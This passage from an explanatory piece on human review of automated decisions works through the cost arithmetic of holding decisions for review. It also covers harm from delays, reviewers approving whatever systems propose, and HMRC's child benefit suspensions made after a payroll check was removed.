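If 5% of the held decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of them, H must be more than 22 times C. If the insurer held ordinary claims, of which 0.5% are wrong, H would have to be more than 222 times C. H will seldom be that high for a late refund, because it excludes whatever the insurer can put right afterwards, but it may well be higher for a wrong refusal of urgent treatment.

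Delay can itself cause lasting harm. A patient who is entitled to treatment may be in pain while she waits, and one company in Medicare's AI-assisted pilot missed its deadlines. Holding decisions for review also takes reviewers away from the random sample used to measure the overall error rate.

The most serious objection is that people may approve whatever the system proposes. If reviewers catch only 39% of errors, as in the programming experiment described earlier, H must be more than 51 times C at the 5% error rate. The organisation may also believe it is much safer than it is.

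In HMRC's first rollout, staff had to act before a payment was suspended. IBTimes UK's *HMRC Child Benefits Crackdown Backfires* describes the system as automated, but HMRC told the National Audit Office that each suspension relied on a manual step by its staff. Those staff suspended payments to thousands of eligible people, at one stage more than 5,000 claimants in a week. They had guidance, but HMRC had removed the payroll check that would have shown them that a claimant still worked in Britain.
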